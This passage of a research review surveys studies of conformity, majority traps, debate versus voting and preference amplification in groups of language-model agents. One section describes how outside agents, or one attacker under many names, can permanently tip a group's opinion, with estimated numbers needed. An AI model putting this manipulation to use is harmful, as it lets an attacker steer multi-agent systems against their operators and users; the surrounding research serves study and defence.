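The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. By this standard, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia estimate that groups can coordinate up to about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried. The evidence at that size is thin. They timed only one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, and they inferred the result for Claude from its measured pull.

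The standard is also strict. With b = 3, a group of 1,000 would count as failing to coordinate because two or three agents dissent at any moment. These limits mark where unanimity ends, but a large majority can persist far beyond them.

The researchers compare the limits with Dunbar's number, the size that informal human groups are thought to reach, about 150 to 300 people. The comparison seems weak. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only read a list of choices.

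The letters had to be meaningless because, when the options were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels no longer cancelled the preference, and the formula stopped fitting. To learn what happens when a model's leaning conflicts with the majority, researchers also have to measure the leaning.

### One hundred pairs of opinions

A second study did so. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used almost the same procedure with nine models and a hundred pairs of opposed positions. Most pairs were political, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", and six were trivial, such as "pizza" and "pasta". For each model and pair, they measured how often an agent picked the first position at different margins, then fitted b and h. (They write the formula as tanh[β(m + h)], so their h is the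 leaning used here divided by b.)

A large enough initial majority can keep agents running on Gemma 3 27B from moving to the opinion they lean toward. When fifty of these agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to self-identification. When 70% started on biological sex, some runs ended on self-identification and others on biological sex. When 90% started there, nearly all runs stayed on biological sex. But the effect depends on the topic and the model. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the Gemma agents moved to renewable energy from every starting point. On the gender pair, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B moved to self-identification from every starting point.

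According to the fitted values, the majority could override the model's own leaning on more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers then tested twenty pairs per model in groups where about 95% of the agents started on the side the model leaned against. The groups that stayed on that side were mostly those the formula predicted would be trapped there.

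That success is not very surprising, because the agents have no memory and each prompt contains only the current list. Running a group therefore amounts to repeating the same single-agent measurement thousands of times. The test confirms that the formula fits those measurements closely enough to predict long runs, but it couldn't have detected effects that occur only in groups, such as agents persuading one another with arguments.

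Outsiders can use the trap to change a group permanently. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues took a group of 50 Gemma agents, added 35 agents that never changed their position, then removed them. On the gender pair, the group adopted the added agents' position and kept it after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

By this arithmetic, the attack can succeed with relatively few agents. Suppose a large group with b = 1.5 and h = −0.05 has settled on B, the option its members lean towards. About 13 immovable supporters of A for every 100 ordinary agents are enough to tip it to A. Returning it to B takes about 8 immovable supporters of B per 100, and without them the group stays at A. In the experiments, the attack sometimes needed fewer than 10 per 100. Since agents respond to the list they see, one attacker posting under many names could have the same effect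 as many attackers.

The set-up affects how common such traps are. The S-shape appeared with all five wordings of the prompt, but the fitted values shifted enough to move some pairs into or out of the trap. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's pull stayed level or rose slightly and the agents' own leaning tended to shrink, which would make larger groups easier to trap as well as slower to escape. This differs from the earlier finding that the pull weakens in larger groups, perhaps because the newer models handle long lists better.

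The researchers expect the problem to grow as models improve, since larger models in a family usually had a stronger pull, though the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. They also switched off or minimised reasoning in the models that offer it, so the results cover only answers given with little or no reasoning. A model that reasons before answering might give the list much less weight, or its reasoning might lead it to agree with the list.

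### How interaction creates a preference

In these experiments, an agent's leaning stays the same however often it has updated, but it can change when agents remember what happened to them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 agents play the naming game, the word-matching task in Passaro and colleagues' simulations. Each agent again remembered only its last five meetings, and the prompt didn't indicate that the agent belonged to a group.

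The words were ten single letters. Most groups agreed on one of them within fifteen rounds. Some letters won far more often than others, even though Llama 2 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no clear preference in their first choice, when their memory was still empty.

The researchers found the cause by limiting the list to two letters (M and Q in one case) and tracking the agents from one meeting to the next. In the first meeting, agents picked both letters about equally often. They repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch, so their choices in the second meeting were balanced too.

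The imbalance appeared in the third round. Agents that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, went back to M 85% of the time. Agents that had played the same two rounds in the opposite order went back to Q only 45% of the time. The model therefore favoured M, but only when its memory contained certain failures, so a test of single agents with empty memories could not have found this. Once M was slightly ahead, agents were more likely to meet partners who played M, match with them and keep playing it.

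Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, mapped this effect across group sizes for four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded. Like Passaro and colleagues, they simulated the groups from tables of each model's measured responses. With 24 agents, interaction did one of three things:

- It amplified a preference that single agents already had. Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose it even more often.
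- It created a preference where there was none. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- It reversed a preference. Llama agents picked "straight" over "gay" when they had no memory, but their groups settled on "gay".

A fixed leaning can explain only the amplification. The other two require a leaning that changes with the agent's memories, which makes the first choice a poor predictor of later ones. Models also differ in how their leanings change. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

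Larger groups were more predictable, as expected from the mean-field argument for groups that start from scratch. GPT-4o groups chose "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. The group size at which one word always won ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Llama's reversal to "gay" appeared only in groups of 6 or more, so a developer who tested pairs would have predicted the wrong word for those groups.

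Flint and colleagues found two explanations for why one word always wins in groups above a certain size. For some pairs of words, agreement on the losing word is unstable, so any small deviation grows. For others, agreement on either word is stable, but a group with empty memories starts on the winning word's side of the tipping point. A temporary push could permanently switch a large group to the losing word only in the second case. Some large Llama groups never agreed on a word. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, and the groups remained mixed.

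### When agents give reasons

Agents that exchange only choices can respond only to how many others made each choice. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had agents give a reason with each choice in more than 10,000 simulated communities. Most communities had 32 agents running on one of four small models: GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B.

Each agent had its own persona, and the links between agents were either friendly or unfriendly. In each of eight rounds, every agent read the latest messages from its friendly and unfriendly neighbours in separate lists, answered a two-option question five times, and sent out the answer it had given most often with one supporting reason. The questions were either mathematics problems with one right and one wrong answer or political statements to agree or disagree with.

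At first, agents often gave different answers when asked the same question five times. As messages arrived, they became more consistent, and groups moved towards consensus or, less often, towards two committed camps. This is what the model predicts when the pull of the majority is above its threshold. (El and colleagues describe the communities as being below a critical temperature, which amounts to the same thing, since temperature stands for randomness.)

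The starting majority didn't always win. On the mathematics problems, wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong, in all four models. Following the majority can't produce that difference by itself, because it strengthens whichever side is ahead. The fitted rule accounts for it by giving agents that currently hold the correct answer more influence over their neighbours than agents that hold the wrong one. The fit can't show whether their reasons are more convincing or the listening model already leans towards the correct answer and is easily persuaded.

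On political statements, majorities switched from left to right more often than from right to left. These agents keep no memory of earlier rounds, so without messages they would keep answering as they did at the start. The shift must therefore come from reading the messages, but it may reflect a habit of agreeing rather than a political leaning. Agreeing with one of the statements, "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", counts as right-leaning. There were only twenty statements, and if most were worded this way, a habit of agreeing would look like a drift to the right. Testing each statement together with its negation, as Brockers and colleagues did, would distinguish the two explanations.

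The fitted S-shaped formula has separate pulls for friendly and unfriendly neighbours, and a leaning that depends on the persona and the question. Friendly neighbours attracted agents more strongly than unfriendly ones repelled them. The researchers tested the formula with a score that gives equal weight to agents that switch and agents that stay, so guessing scores 50%.

The rule with friendly and unfriendly links scored 75% to 86% when predicting the next round and 61% to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions. A forecast that nobody ever switches scored 53% to 65% over eight rounds. For Gemma, a simpler rule in which everyone responds to the group's average did about as well over eight rounds as the rule with links.

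The formula gives a real but limited advantage in predicting individual agents. It does better on totals, and reproduced the shares of groups that kept, lost or reversed their majority to within about 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Part of the remaining uncertainty comes from chance, since repeated runs of the same group on the same question often ended differently. The formula also worked beyond small models and groups of identical models. In communities of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash, it scored about 80% on the next round and 67% to 70% over eight rounds.

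### Do forced choices reveal values?

Choosing between "k" and "z" involves no values. When nothing distinguishes two options, following the majority is a sensible way to coordinate, and an agent that does so may still refuse to follow a majority on a question it has a view about. The experiment measures how strongly models respond to a count of their peers' choices, but they may respond more or less strongly on moral questions. In the study of a hundred pairs, the majority's pull and the agents' own leaning both varied from pair to pair.

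The political pairs are closer to real opinions, but the format leaves out most of what makes up a position. An agent had to choose one of two labels, such as "capitalism" or "socialism", with no question, definition or room to qualify its answer. The main prompt presented the other participants as AI agents. If the prompt listed them all as giving the same answer, a model could reasonably take that as a sign that the user expects it.

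The software also discarded any reply that matched neither label and kept the agent's previous position. If a group started on the side its model leans against, an agent that refused to choose would therefore be miscounted as conforming.

The word "misalignment" in the titles also suggests more than the studies measure. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what the same agents choose from an even start, so even a group that settles on "pasta" can be misaligned. Flint and colleagues say that their measure compares a group's outcome with its members' preferences and doesn't correspond to misalignment with human values.

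Agents in a trapped group keep their original values. They have no memory and their parameters don't change, so an agent from the group gives its original answer when asked alone. The group's past affects them only through the list of current choices, so clearing that list would free the group.

Users and attackers, however, care about a model's output, and a model that supports one side when tested alone can support the other for as long as its peers do. This is worrying, and it would matter most where the choices have consequences. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applies the same equation to such a task. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose stock portfolios, read one another's choices and revised their own over seven rounds. They started with a moderate preference for American companies. At low sampling temperatures (settings that make a model's replies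 less random), they agreed on heavily American portfolios within a round or two, and these earned lower returns relative to the world market than the portfolios chosen at higher temperatures.

Okawa found that randomness and mixing different kinds of agents each weakened this effect. In groups this small, the threshold is gradual, so a slightly stronger pull makes a biased consensus more likely but not certain.

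In both studies by De Marzo's teams, by contrast, changing the temperature made little difference to how agents responded to a majority. This may be because the randomness in those studies came mainly from the shuffled lists and random names. If a model almost always gives the same answer to a particular list, raising the temperature a little changes few replies, whereas a portfolio leaves many choices open. Developers who hope to prevent herding by raising the temperature would have to check that it works on their task.

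## Does discussion improve a group's judgement or only reduce its variety?

Losing variety may be worthwhile if discussion brings a group closer to the truth, as it did on balance for mathematics problems in El and colleagues' communities. Developers hope for the same from multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The group's answer is the one most agents give at the end. Since the agents could have voted without debating, a fair test compares that answer with the result of a vote on their first answers.

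### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads one peer, which is equally well informed and so is right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the agent's belief rises to 7/11, or about 0.64. If the peer is wrong, it falls to 6/11, or about 0.55. The expected belief is

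0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

In general, suppose an agent has a total count of S and belief p in the right answer, and reads N answers from agents whose average belief is q. Its expected new belief is

(Sp + Nq) / (S + N)

This is averaging again, with less weight on others as the counts build up. The expected belief stays at p exactly when q equals p. Choi and colleagues prove that q always equals p when identical agents all read one another. In a line or a ring, q can differ from p after one round, because chance gives neighbours different beliefs.

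Even if the expected belief stays the same, beliefs can change in any one debate. If five agents with counts of 6 and 4 all read one another, themselves included, their shared belief typically ends up about 0.14 above or below the initial 0.6. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a right majority 68% of the time, because some of their errors cancel out. After a long debate under this model, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only about 66% of the time, because all five have read the same messages and their errors cancel out less often. If they instead copied one another at random until they were unanimous, the group would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

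Even when debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged, it can make the group's answer worse, because it reduces the variety of answers that makes voting effective.

### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues tested this with groups of five agents running on Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a single agent, for a two-round debate in which every agent reads all the others' responses, and for a vote without debate.

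| Task | Qwen: one agent | Qwen: debate | Qwen: vote | Llama: one agent | Llama: debate | Llama: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 76 | 99 | 73 | 82 | 89 |
| School mathematics | 87 | 89 | 94 | 74 | 79 | 87 |
| Medical exam | 79 | 81 | 79 | 74 | 79 | 82 |
| Formal logic | 49 | 56 | 54 | 38 | 52 | 52 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 79 | 80 | 80 | 63 | 68 | 69 |
| Common sense | 82 | 86 | 83 | 68 | 73 | 78 |
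| Picking the more helpful or harmless text | 48 | 50 | 49 | 44 | 52 | 50 |
| Average | 72 | 74 | 77 | 62 | 69 | 72 |

Voting did better than debate on average for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. For Qwen, however, voting's whole lead came from the two mathematical tasks. On the other five, debate was about one point ahead, which is within the noise (the gap on formal logic was two questions). Voting probably does well in mathematics because the answers are open-ended numbers. Wrong answers scatter over many values, so two agents with the right number can outvote three that are wrong in different ways.

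The pattern was similar for larger models. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting mostly scored within about a point of each other. With roles such as doctor or psychologist, Qwen agents did slightly better on the medical exam by debating (84%) than by voting (82%).

Some earlier evidence in favour of debate may be due to how researchers extracted the agents' final answers. When Choi and colleagues used an earlier study's extraction method, debate scored 75% on school mathematics and voting scored 67%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and debate scored 89%.

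The evidence for the martingale model is mixed. Choi and colleagues show that the agents' mean accuracy stays nearly flat over five rounds on most tasks, but those curves seem to begin after the first exchange of answers. A Qwen agent working alone got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, while debating agents averaged 54% in the first recorded round and 49% in the fifth. If the first recorded round does follow an exchange, that exchange caused most of the drop, and the martingale model doesn't explain it. A more direct test supports the model better. The researchers ran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same starting point, and mean accuracy changed by at most 0.023.

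The model also suggests that debate would improve if agents were less likely to abandon right answers. When the software froze every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. No real system can do that, since it requires having the answers in advance. In one practical version, agents keep their answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In another, they adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both did better than ordinary debate, but the best result, 76.3%, was slightly below the 76.9% from a simple vote.

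### When some answers count for more

The martingale depends on every answer adding one count, whatever the reasoning behind it. Suppose the agent with counts of 6 and 4 gives right answers double weight because the arguments for them are better. Its expected belief in the right answer then rises from 0.6 to 0.618 after it reads one peer. If it instead gives wrong answers double weight because the agents giving them sound surer, its expected belief falls to 0.582. These small shifts add up over rounds and peers.

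*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (October 2026) compares the neutral result with a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat voting. In their theory, a first-round answer that strongly fits the correct idea raises the expected accuracy of the next round. The theories differ over whether agents can recognise a good answer when they read one.

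In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that discussion often fails to improve small models' judgement. They had groups of three agents debate for two rounds and compared the groups' votes before and after. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five samples of 100 questions.

| Group | Common sense | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
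| Three Mistral 7B | 44 → 39 | 34 → 24 | 44 → 46 |
| Three Llama 3.1 8B | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 88 → 84 |
| Three GPT-4o mini | 76 → 75 | 81 → 82 | 94 → 94 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58 → 50 | 52 → 44 | 83 → 76 |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66 → 64 | 65 → 68 | 88 → 93 |
| One of each | 67 → 65 | 58 → 63 | 87 → 90 |

Debate lowered the score on common-sense questions in all ten groups tested, though some of the drops are within sampling error. It raised the score on school mathematics in six of the ten. Agents can check a peer's steps most easily in mathematics, so this pattern fits the idea that debate helps when agents can tell a good argument from a bad one.

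Loss of variety can't explain all the harm done by debate. A vote among three Mistral agents scored about 34% on exam questions, no better than a single Mistral agent, so voting had no advantage to lose. After debate, the score fell to 24%, about what guessing among four options would give, which suggests that the agents' own answers got worse.

Across all the debates, agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This looks like majority-following, but majority-following alone would mostly preserve the result of the first vote. For the vote to get worse, agents must sometimes have left a correct majority or settled a three-way split on a wrong answer, and in those cases a wrong argument persuaded them without a majority behind it.

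Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents give less weight to agreement by telling them they would score a point for each correct answer. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases there were more of them.

Debate can also help in some cases and hurt in others while leaving the overall result almost unchanged. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), agents debated how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Debate improved 249 labels and worsened 236. When the first answer was uncertain, debate improved 54 labels and introduced 41 errors, but when the first answer was very confident, 62% of the changes were for the worse. Limiting debate to the least certain 14% of cases protected most of the confident answers from harmful changes.

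Training agents may work better than instructing them. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, rewarding high confidence in right answers. They also trained the agents to use the confidence ratings of others. In their version of the counting model, this gives right answers more weight on average, and belief drifts towards the truth. The theory in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches the same result for agents trained to criticise what they read.

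Zhu and colleagues also start the debate with more varied answers, by sampling a larger pool and keeping as many different answers as possible. Together with the confidence training, this beat both ordinary debate and voting on six sets of questions. The reasoning behind the varied start is less secure. If seven of ten sampled answers agree and the other three all differ, the selection keeps one copy of each of the four answers and discards the information that one was far more common. The proof that this helps assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed, which is plausible only if the agents can pick out the right one.

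### Newer models argue without moving

The models in those comparisons are mostly small and date from 2023 and 2024. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested newer ones: three versions of GPT-5.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Groups of two or three debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. The questions have no right answer, so the study measures how often agents change their minds but can't show whether the changes are improvements.

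Before each turn, an agent received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The instruction had a large effect on what agents told one another, but their own answers hardly changed. Depending on the group, agents strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under a friendly instruction and 10% to 19% under a hostile one. At the end of a debate, they still held their first answer in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

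This is partly because the agents strongly agreed with most of what they read, even without a tone instruction. So Qian secretly told some agents to oppose the central claim of the message they were answering. Their partners changed answers in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

The counting model gives an agent's own last answer the same weight as anyone else's, but here it had far more. The option Qwen chose had a probability of 46% before Qwen stated an answer and 93% once that answer was in its context. A peer's objection usually changed this probability very little, though it did make Qwen endorse the wording of its earlier position less fully.

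In two-agent debates between GPT-5.6 models, every agent that strongly agreed with a peer's objection also switched its answer, and in groups of mixed models 55% did (each figure rests on 20 cases or fewer). One agent switched after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent hadn't considered. An argument seems to have either almost no effect or a nearly decisive one, depending on whether it contains something new to the listener. Agents with the same prompt and training rarely have anything new to tell one another. Qian therefore suggests giving them different information or tools, but didn't test this.

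### What agents lose alone and what they lose together

When a question has no right answer, agreement can't count as an improvement in the group's judgement. A group that simulates the public, or serves as a panel of independent judges, is useful only as long as its members differ. Measuring how much discussion reduces that variety requires a comparison run in which each agent answers alone.

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, paired every group run with a solo run. They gave 25 agents roles such as nurse, accountant or retiree, and starting positions spread evenly from strongly against to strongly for. In the group run, the agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political direction of a country for ten rounds. In the solo run, each agent saw only its own previous statement and wrote a new one every round, whereas the agents in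 Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' comparison stayed silent. Both runs used the same first-round texts, so they started with the same variety.

The researchers repeated this for three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), three sets of random choices and three networks, which gave 108 group runs. A separate model rated each text on a seven-step scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers measured variety as the variance of those scores.

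Groups ended less varied than their solo runs in 98 of the 108 comparisons. Solo agents lost 44% of their variance on average. Groups lost 86% when everyone read everyone, 82% in a network with two loosely linked communities, and 70% in a ring with a few shortcuts. With the agents' self-reported positions, the difference between the ring and the groups where everyone read everyone was less clear, but groups were again less varied than solo agents in 98 of 108 cases.

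In the solo run, variance fell from 0.573 to 0.315 between the first and second rounds and then stayed level. A steady pull towards the model's own leaning would have continued over several rounds. A simpler explanation may account for at least part of the fall, since only the first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned position. The solo run is valuable because it reveals such effects even when their cause is unknown. Without it, the whole loss of variance would have looked like the result of discussion.

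Discussion also made agents more extreme, raising their average distance from neutral from 0.70 to 0.78, while for solo agents it fell to 0.60. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had a position ended on the same side, and in 21 of those, all 25 agents held the same extreme position. These groups started evenly balanced, so averaging would have brought them to neutral. The result looks more like agents following the majority.

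The collapse happened even though every prompt restated the agent's starting position and 13 of the 25 agents had an instruction to favour information that supported their beliefs. Both features should have protected the minority, although the study didn't test what would have happened without them.

These results and Qian's aren't necessarily in conflict. Qian's agents gave their own models' answers, so the models' leanings gave them no reason to change those answers. Fadel and colleagues assigned positions to their agents, many of them far from anything the model would have chosen. Their groups were also much larger, their models weaker and their discussions longer. Discussion may first erode the personas that a model wouldn't hold by itself.

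Agents used to check one another should record their judgements before they read anyone else's, which is also the practical lesson of the voting experiments. About 62% to 69% of the fall in groups' variance over ten rounds had already happened by the second round.

### Prompts that buy about one round

Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of preserving variety through the prompts and the software around them.

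In Private Anchor, each agent writes a private reply and a public one that its neighbours read. The prompt for the public reply tells the agent how much to rely on its own view, as a percentage between 75% and 95%. The percentage rises to 95% when several neighbours have just moved in the same direction without giving reasons.

Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate changes what agents read. The software removes names, merges nearly identical arguments and groups the rest by side. If one side has almost vanished, the software shows that side's recent arguments again. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite order. Its position changes only if both answers move the same way, and then only by the smaller of the two moves. An agent that hasn't moved for two rounds must also respond to an argument for the opposite side.

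Role-Grounding Reasoning is the simplest. Before answering, an agent writes one sentence about the question from the everyday experience of its role, then has to reason from it.

| Strategy | Runs with more variance than without it (of 108) | Average final variance | Average round in which variance had halved | Runs in which it halved by round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.113 | 2.84 | 105 |
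| Private Anchor, public replies | 65 | 0.179 | 3.88 | 89 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 68 | 0.169 | 2.85 | 104 |
| Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate | 84 | 0.226 | 3.95 | 91 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 74 | 0.187 | 3.64 | 84 |

Among runs in which variance halved, three of the four series delayed the halving by about one round, but that loss still occurred in most runs. The solo runs ended with an average variance of 0.324, so even the most effective strategy restored only about half of the variance lost through discussion.

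The exception, Private Anchor, delayed convergence in what agents told one another, but their private replies converged as early as ordinary replies did without any strategy. The instruction to resist the group seems to have changed what agents said in public for a while, but not to have protected their private views as intended.

Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate had the best results. No run ended in complete agreement, compared with 21 without it, and only 5 ended with all positions on one side, compared with 32. But some of that success comes from the design, because a rule that blocks any move on which two answers disagree will keep positions apart even if it blocks good reasons along with bad ones. The researchers also used the same rating model to determine which moves the rule allows and to measure the outcome, and they didn't check the quality of the arguments. They can't say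 whether the agents kept their variety by thinking more independently or just became harder to persuade.

In terms of the classical rules, the prompts worked more like self-weight, which slows agreement, than like stubbornness, which leaves a permanent difference. A delay of one round is useful in a short discussion but of little use in one that lasts ten rounds. Groups that would have kept their variety anyway mostly ended with less of it when the strategies were used. Much of that reduction is probably chance, since a run selected for unusually high variance will tend to have lower variance when repeated.

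### Trusting some agents less

Variety isn't worth protecting when one agent keeps repeating a wrong answer. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied how to defend a group against agents that try to dominate it this way. They found that making every other agent more stubborn usually helps, but also makes it harder for the group to agree when it should. The defence they developed instead reduces the weight of unreliable agents only.

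The system's operator includes some questions with known answers and scores the answer each agent gives before seeing the others' answers. This provides the record of starting answers that Eger's model requires. The software then adds a trust score to each agent's messages, with an instruction for readers to rely on it more than on the number of agents who agree.

In one version, agents first answer ten test questions, and each agent's trust score is the square of its accuracy. An agent that gets 80% right has a trust score of 0.64, and one that gets 40% right has 0.16, so squaring widens the gap between good and poor agents. In another, all agents start with equal trust, and the operator updates the scores on a random 20% of the questions as the work goes on.

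Abedini and colleagues measured how often ordinary agents abandoned a right answer for a wrong one under the influence of such an agent. The ten test questions reduced that rate for all five models, for example from 22% to 3% for Qwen3-235B and from 49% to 21% for the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. The random updates reduced it for four of the five, but for MiniMax-M2.5 it rose from 10% to 16%. Scores fixed after the test become misleading if an agent's behaviour later changes, so the researchers also combined the test with continuing updates.

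The defence protects accuracy by concentrating influence in the agents it trusts. If those agents all share a bias that the test questions don't reveal, the group will adopt it too, as Eger's biased crowd did. The method also needs questions with known answers, so an operator can't use it to decide which of Fadel and colleagues' agents deserves more weight on immigration.

### Different models instead of different roles

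Another approach uses agents that differ in more than their instructions. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models*, placed 48 agents in networks and asked them whether statements about medicines were correct, such as that terbutaline treats asthma. In some groups, all agents ran on the same general-purpose version of Llama 3. In others, the agents ran on a mix of that model and 14 versions of the same size that developers had trained further on fields such as medicine, chemistry or computer security. The researchers assigned roles separately from the models, so an agent running on the medical model might be labelled "mathematician".

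Over 2,560 runs of ten rounds each, roles changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on how far the group agreed. Specialist models had a large effect on how much agreement changed from start to end. In an earlier summary based on half as many runs, Savcisens and colleagues reported that specialists more than doubled this change. Some agents in the mixed groups consistently had more influence on their neighbours than others did.

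This doesn't mean that specialists slow convergence, because agents with the same model and role receive identical prompts, so they start in complete agreement and cannot converge further. A mixed group that starts divided can, and a larger change in agreement may only reflect that initial division. The experiment does suggest that giving copies of one model different job titles is a poor substitute for using different models. Fadel and colleagues' results also suggest this. After ten rounds, a simple text classifier could guess an agent's role from its statement only 18% of the time, barely above the 16% expected by chance.

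## How does training on one another's outputs change models' preferences?

Using different models instead of different job titles keeps a group varied only while the models stay different. Training, the more lasting of the two channels of influence, can make them more alike, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote or selected.

In a retraining loop, models answer a set of prompts, and a judge, which can be a person, another model or an automatic score, keeps some of the answers. Developers then train the models on those answers. The next round starts from the retrained models, whose answers already reflect the judge's earlier choices.

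OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit in the company's models to such a loop. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often, and ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The score used in training to reward a nerdy style was higher for answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

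The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality. OpenAI then used some outputs as training examples for later models, and GPT-5.5's examples contained many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI doesn't report how much of that increase came from reused outputs and how much from the reward. Both could have contributed, because GPT-5.5's training began before anyone had found the cause.

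### How a mild preference compounds

Suppose models give answer A half the time and answer B half the time. A judge sees random pairs of answers and, when a pair contains one of each, picks A 60% of the time. If A's current share is p, a pair contains two As with probability p² and one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). A's share of the selected answers is then

p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

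If training reproduces that share exactly, A rises from 50% of outputs to 55%, 60% and 65% over the first three rounds, then reaches 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. The models end up giving A almost every time, even though the judge's preference stays at 60 to 40.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived the general rule. The judge sees K random answers and picks answer x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much the judge likes x. Each round multiplies the share of x by the average, over random sets of competing answers y, of

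K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y₁) + … + e^r(yₖ₋₁))

In the example, K is 2 and A's reward exceeds B's by ln 1.5. The fraction for A is 1 against another A and 1.2 against B. A and B are equally common in the first round, so the average is 1.1 and A rises from 50% to 55%. The models change faster when the judge has more answers to choose from. If K is very large, A's odds grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, and A reaches 77% after three rounds, compared with 65% when K is 2.

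Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is an answer's reward, rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Selection therefore reduces the variety it depends on. For example, A gains 5 percentage points when the answers are evenly split, but only 1.8 when A is at 90%. If models train only on selected answers, the answers with the highest reward are the only ones that remain, and they keep their original proportions relative to one another.

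In this theory, selection can't produce an answer that the first models never gave, just as averaging can't move a group outside its initial range of opinions. But selection can move the whole group to one end of that range, even if few of the first answers were there.

Fresh data limits the change. The table extends the example so that every round also includes data from the original source, in which A and B are equally common.

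| Fresh data in each round | A's share after 3 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 75% | 79% | 79% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

No answer in the fresh data can disappear, because each round adds some of it back. How far the models still move depends on the amount of fresh data relative to the strength of the selection. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the movement is limited when fresh data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the total, where K is the number of answers the judge picks from. That threshold is half for two answers and three quarters for four. The condition is stricter than necessary in the example, where 10% fresh data is enough to prevent a takeover.

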